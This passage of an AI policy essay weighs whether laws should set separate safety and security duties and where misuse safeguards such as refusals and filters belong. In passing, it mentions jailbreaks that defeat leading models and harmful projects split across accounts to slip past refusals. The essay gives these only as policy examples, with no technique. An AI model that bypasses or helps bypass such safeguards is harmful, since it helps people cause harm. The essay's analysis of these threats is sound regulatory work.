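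Much of this debate goes back to Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. They want policymakers to name both objectives explicitly so that neither gets lost, but they do not propose merging the two fields.

Safety engineers have mostly dealt with accidents, whose frequency they can often estimate from past data, while security engineers assume an opponent who looks for the weakest point. A fault that would occur by accident once in a million uses might occur every time for an attacker who knows how to trigger it.

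A legal standard for safety can set a maximum accident rate. Henry Papadatos notes in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that American aviation regulators accept fewer than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. Setting such a limit for break-ins would be much harder, because thieves change their methods when the defences change.

Later papers have distinguished safety from security more sharply. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, base the distinction on intent. They compare safety to a checksum, which detects accidental errors in a message, and security to a cryptographic code that an enemy cannot forge without the key. They suggest that safety regulation should emphasise testing before release, and that security regulation should emphasise cybersecurity standards and incident response.

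Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that confusing safety with security weakens the methods of both. One of their examples is "red-teaming", which in cybersecurity means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, the term has come to mean probing a model for harmful answers. A statute that required red-teaming without defining it could let a company choose the easier kind.

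These differences are real, but they do not separate misuse safeguards from weight security, because a customer seeking help with a nerve agent looks for the weakest point just as someone trying to steal the weights does. The first premise is therefore a good reason to test for attacks and accidents separately, but not to put refusals and encryption under different duties.

The maturity of assessment methods does not neatly separate safety from security either. Brundage and colleagues report that ordinary security audits are well established, while outside assessment of weight protection and of resistance to adversarial attacks is much less developed. A company can get a respected certificate for the security of its office network, but no comparable one for its models' refusals or its defences against weight theft.

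Separate standards can also leave gaps. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes two EU programmes for cybersecurity standards, one under the AI Act and one under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products in general. A coding agent sold as connected software must satisfy both laws, and the paper argues that the gap between the programmes is substantive as well as procedural. Both programmes concern cybersecurity, so separating safety from security would not have prevented the gap.

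The second premise has better support. Qi and colleagues searched a 2023 technical report on Meta's language models and found 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security", none of them about AI security. They also describe how the US Food and Drug Administration already had risk-management rules for medical devices but still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure manufacturers considered cybersecurity. Congress added a legal requirement in 2022.

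Scoring safety and security separately makes weaknesses in either one easier to see. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' containment measures separately from their deployment safeguards. One company scored 13% on deployment, partly because its framework listed refusals and output filters only as measures it "might" use. A single grade for the whole framework could have hidden that weakness.

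Defenders of joint duties can reply that the problem comes from giving a single verdict, which a joint plan does not have to do. The EU Code requires companies to meet both standards, so excellent encryption does not make up for poor refusals. Separate duties can also hide a weakness that falls between them. Brundage and colleagues note that people have split harmful projects into innocent-looking parts and spread them over several accounts. The team responsible for refusals might see only harmless questions and the team responsible for account security only valid logins, so each could pass its own audit despite the misuse.

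The third premise has a precedent in nuclear policy. According to Qi and colleagues, American officials often found it easier to share nuclear safety techniques with other countries than nuclear security techniques, which could reveal weaknesses in their own systems. The officials had to define the boundary between the two carefully, because Chinese and Russian each use one word for both ideas. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) finds the same difficulty in Chinese writing on AI, where a literal translation of "safety and security protocol" would use the same word twice.

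Some observers also want more openness about safety. CSET said the EU Code's limits on publication significantly reduce public scrutiny. Writing in AI Frontiers, Papadatos, who gave feedback on the Code during its public consultation, welcomed the summaries but thought it would be better to publish everything except dangerous details.

However, in both safety and security, companies need some secrecy and the public needs some openness. The phrases that trigger an output filter should stay secret even though the filter is a safety mitigation. A company could disclose which kinds of attacker its security aims to stop without explaining how it stops them. Redaction rules can separate what to withhold from what to publish, passage by passage, and an independent reviewer can check the result. Brundage and colleagues give the example of METR, which read an unredacted safety document and reported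 publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

Of the three premises, the second gives the best reason for separate standards. None of them gives a strong reason for separate plans.

### Where misuse safeguards belong

A legislature that adopts separate standards for safety and security still has to decide which one applies to refusal training and filters. Writers have proposed grouping these safeguards with cybersecurity, with safety, or in a separate category.

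The argument for treating misuse as a cybersecurity matter is that misuse is deliberate. Lin and colleagues treat someone who tricks a chatbot into writing malware as an attacker exploiting a weakness. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) groups "harmful misuse" with attacks on models and conventional system security, on the grounds that planning for attackers is a different discipline from quality control. The British government moved in the same direction in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and emphasised national security and criminal misuse. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the draft cybersecurity standard under the EU's AI Act also covers manipulation of a model through prompts.

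Treating misuse safeguards as a security duty would make a violation easier to prove in one respect, because a working jailbreak would be direct evidence of a security failure. Qi and colleagues defend this reasoning. They argue that early jailbreaks showed that the guardrail had failed, even though critics dismissed the resulting bomb-making instructions as useless, and that the same failure in a stronger model could be much more harmful. But if skilled testers can jailbreak every leading model, a strict rule would put every developer in breach. A court would probably look for a more lenient test, and the enforcer would again have to argue about whether the safeguards were reasonable.

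Intent is also an awkward basis for classifying safeguards. A refusal works the same way on a poisoner and a curious student, and the developer has to train the model to refuse before either of them uses it. Lin and colleagues run into this difficulty when they treat bypassing a model's filters as a security matter but list content filters and training on human feedback as safety mechanisms. Their definition works better for classifying incidents than for classifying the measures that make up most of a risk plan.

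The EU Code puts misuse safeguards under safety. This has some support in ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international standard on safety, which calls for designers to anticipate "reasonably foreseeable misuse", according to Singhal. Khlaaf and Myers West cite the same guide but object to treating misuse as a safety risk. In their view, safety engineers assess the hazards of a system in a particular use, and a broad concern that people may misuse a technology is not such a hazard.

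The guide's phrase refers to predictable human behaviour, which clearly includes a tired worker ignoring a warning and less clearly includes a poisoner. Still, developers can predict that some users will ask for help with weapons, so it seems reasonable to read the phrase as covering deliberate misuse too.

Under a safety standard, an enforcer can look at the combined effect of all the safeguards, but good averages can hide a serious weakness. A model might refuse 99% of plainly worded requests and still fail every time against one well-known trick. The EU Code addresses this by requiring safety mitigations to withstand jailbreaking.

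A negligence case could also fail on causation. Qi and colleagues suggest that if a company had followed best practice and a user bypassed its guardrails, an American court might decide that the user's actions broke the causal link between the company and the harm. The company could raise that defence whether the guardrails were called "safety" or "security" measures, but a statute that expressly required resistance to deliberate misuse would weaken it.

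That is one advantage of treating misuse as a separate category. Brundage and colleagues list it separately from unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes securing model weights as important both for preventing misuse and for protecting intellectual property. On that view, weight security is one of several ways to reduce misuse.

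A separate class of duties makes omissions easier to find. Brundage and colleagues compared the main regulatory texts and rated information security as fully included in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but misuse as only partially included. They rated both as fully included in the EU Code. A separate class would also let a legislature require tests of how a model responds both to ordinary harmful requests and to people trying to defeat its safeguards.

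A separate class for misuse safeguards creates more boundaries to argue about. A company might classify a measure that serves two purposes, such as a limit on output, under whichever heading has the weaker standard. A law could prevent this by applying every relevant standard to such a measure. With that rule, a separate class is probably the easiest of the three placements to enforce. The EU Code gets most of the same benefit by putting misuse safeguards under safety and having them tested against attackers.

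Singhal raises a more basic objection that applies to all three placements. He argues that frontier AI laws and company frameworks mostly provide security, whatever they call it, because they enforce boundaries that developers set for their own models. Real safety would mean comparing the risk of the whole deployed system with what society will tolerate. This criticism fits SB 53 better than SB 1047, which set its own standard. If California gave misuse its own heading in SB 53 and changed nothing else, companies would still decide how much to promise under it.
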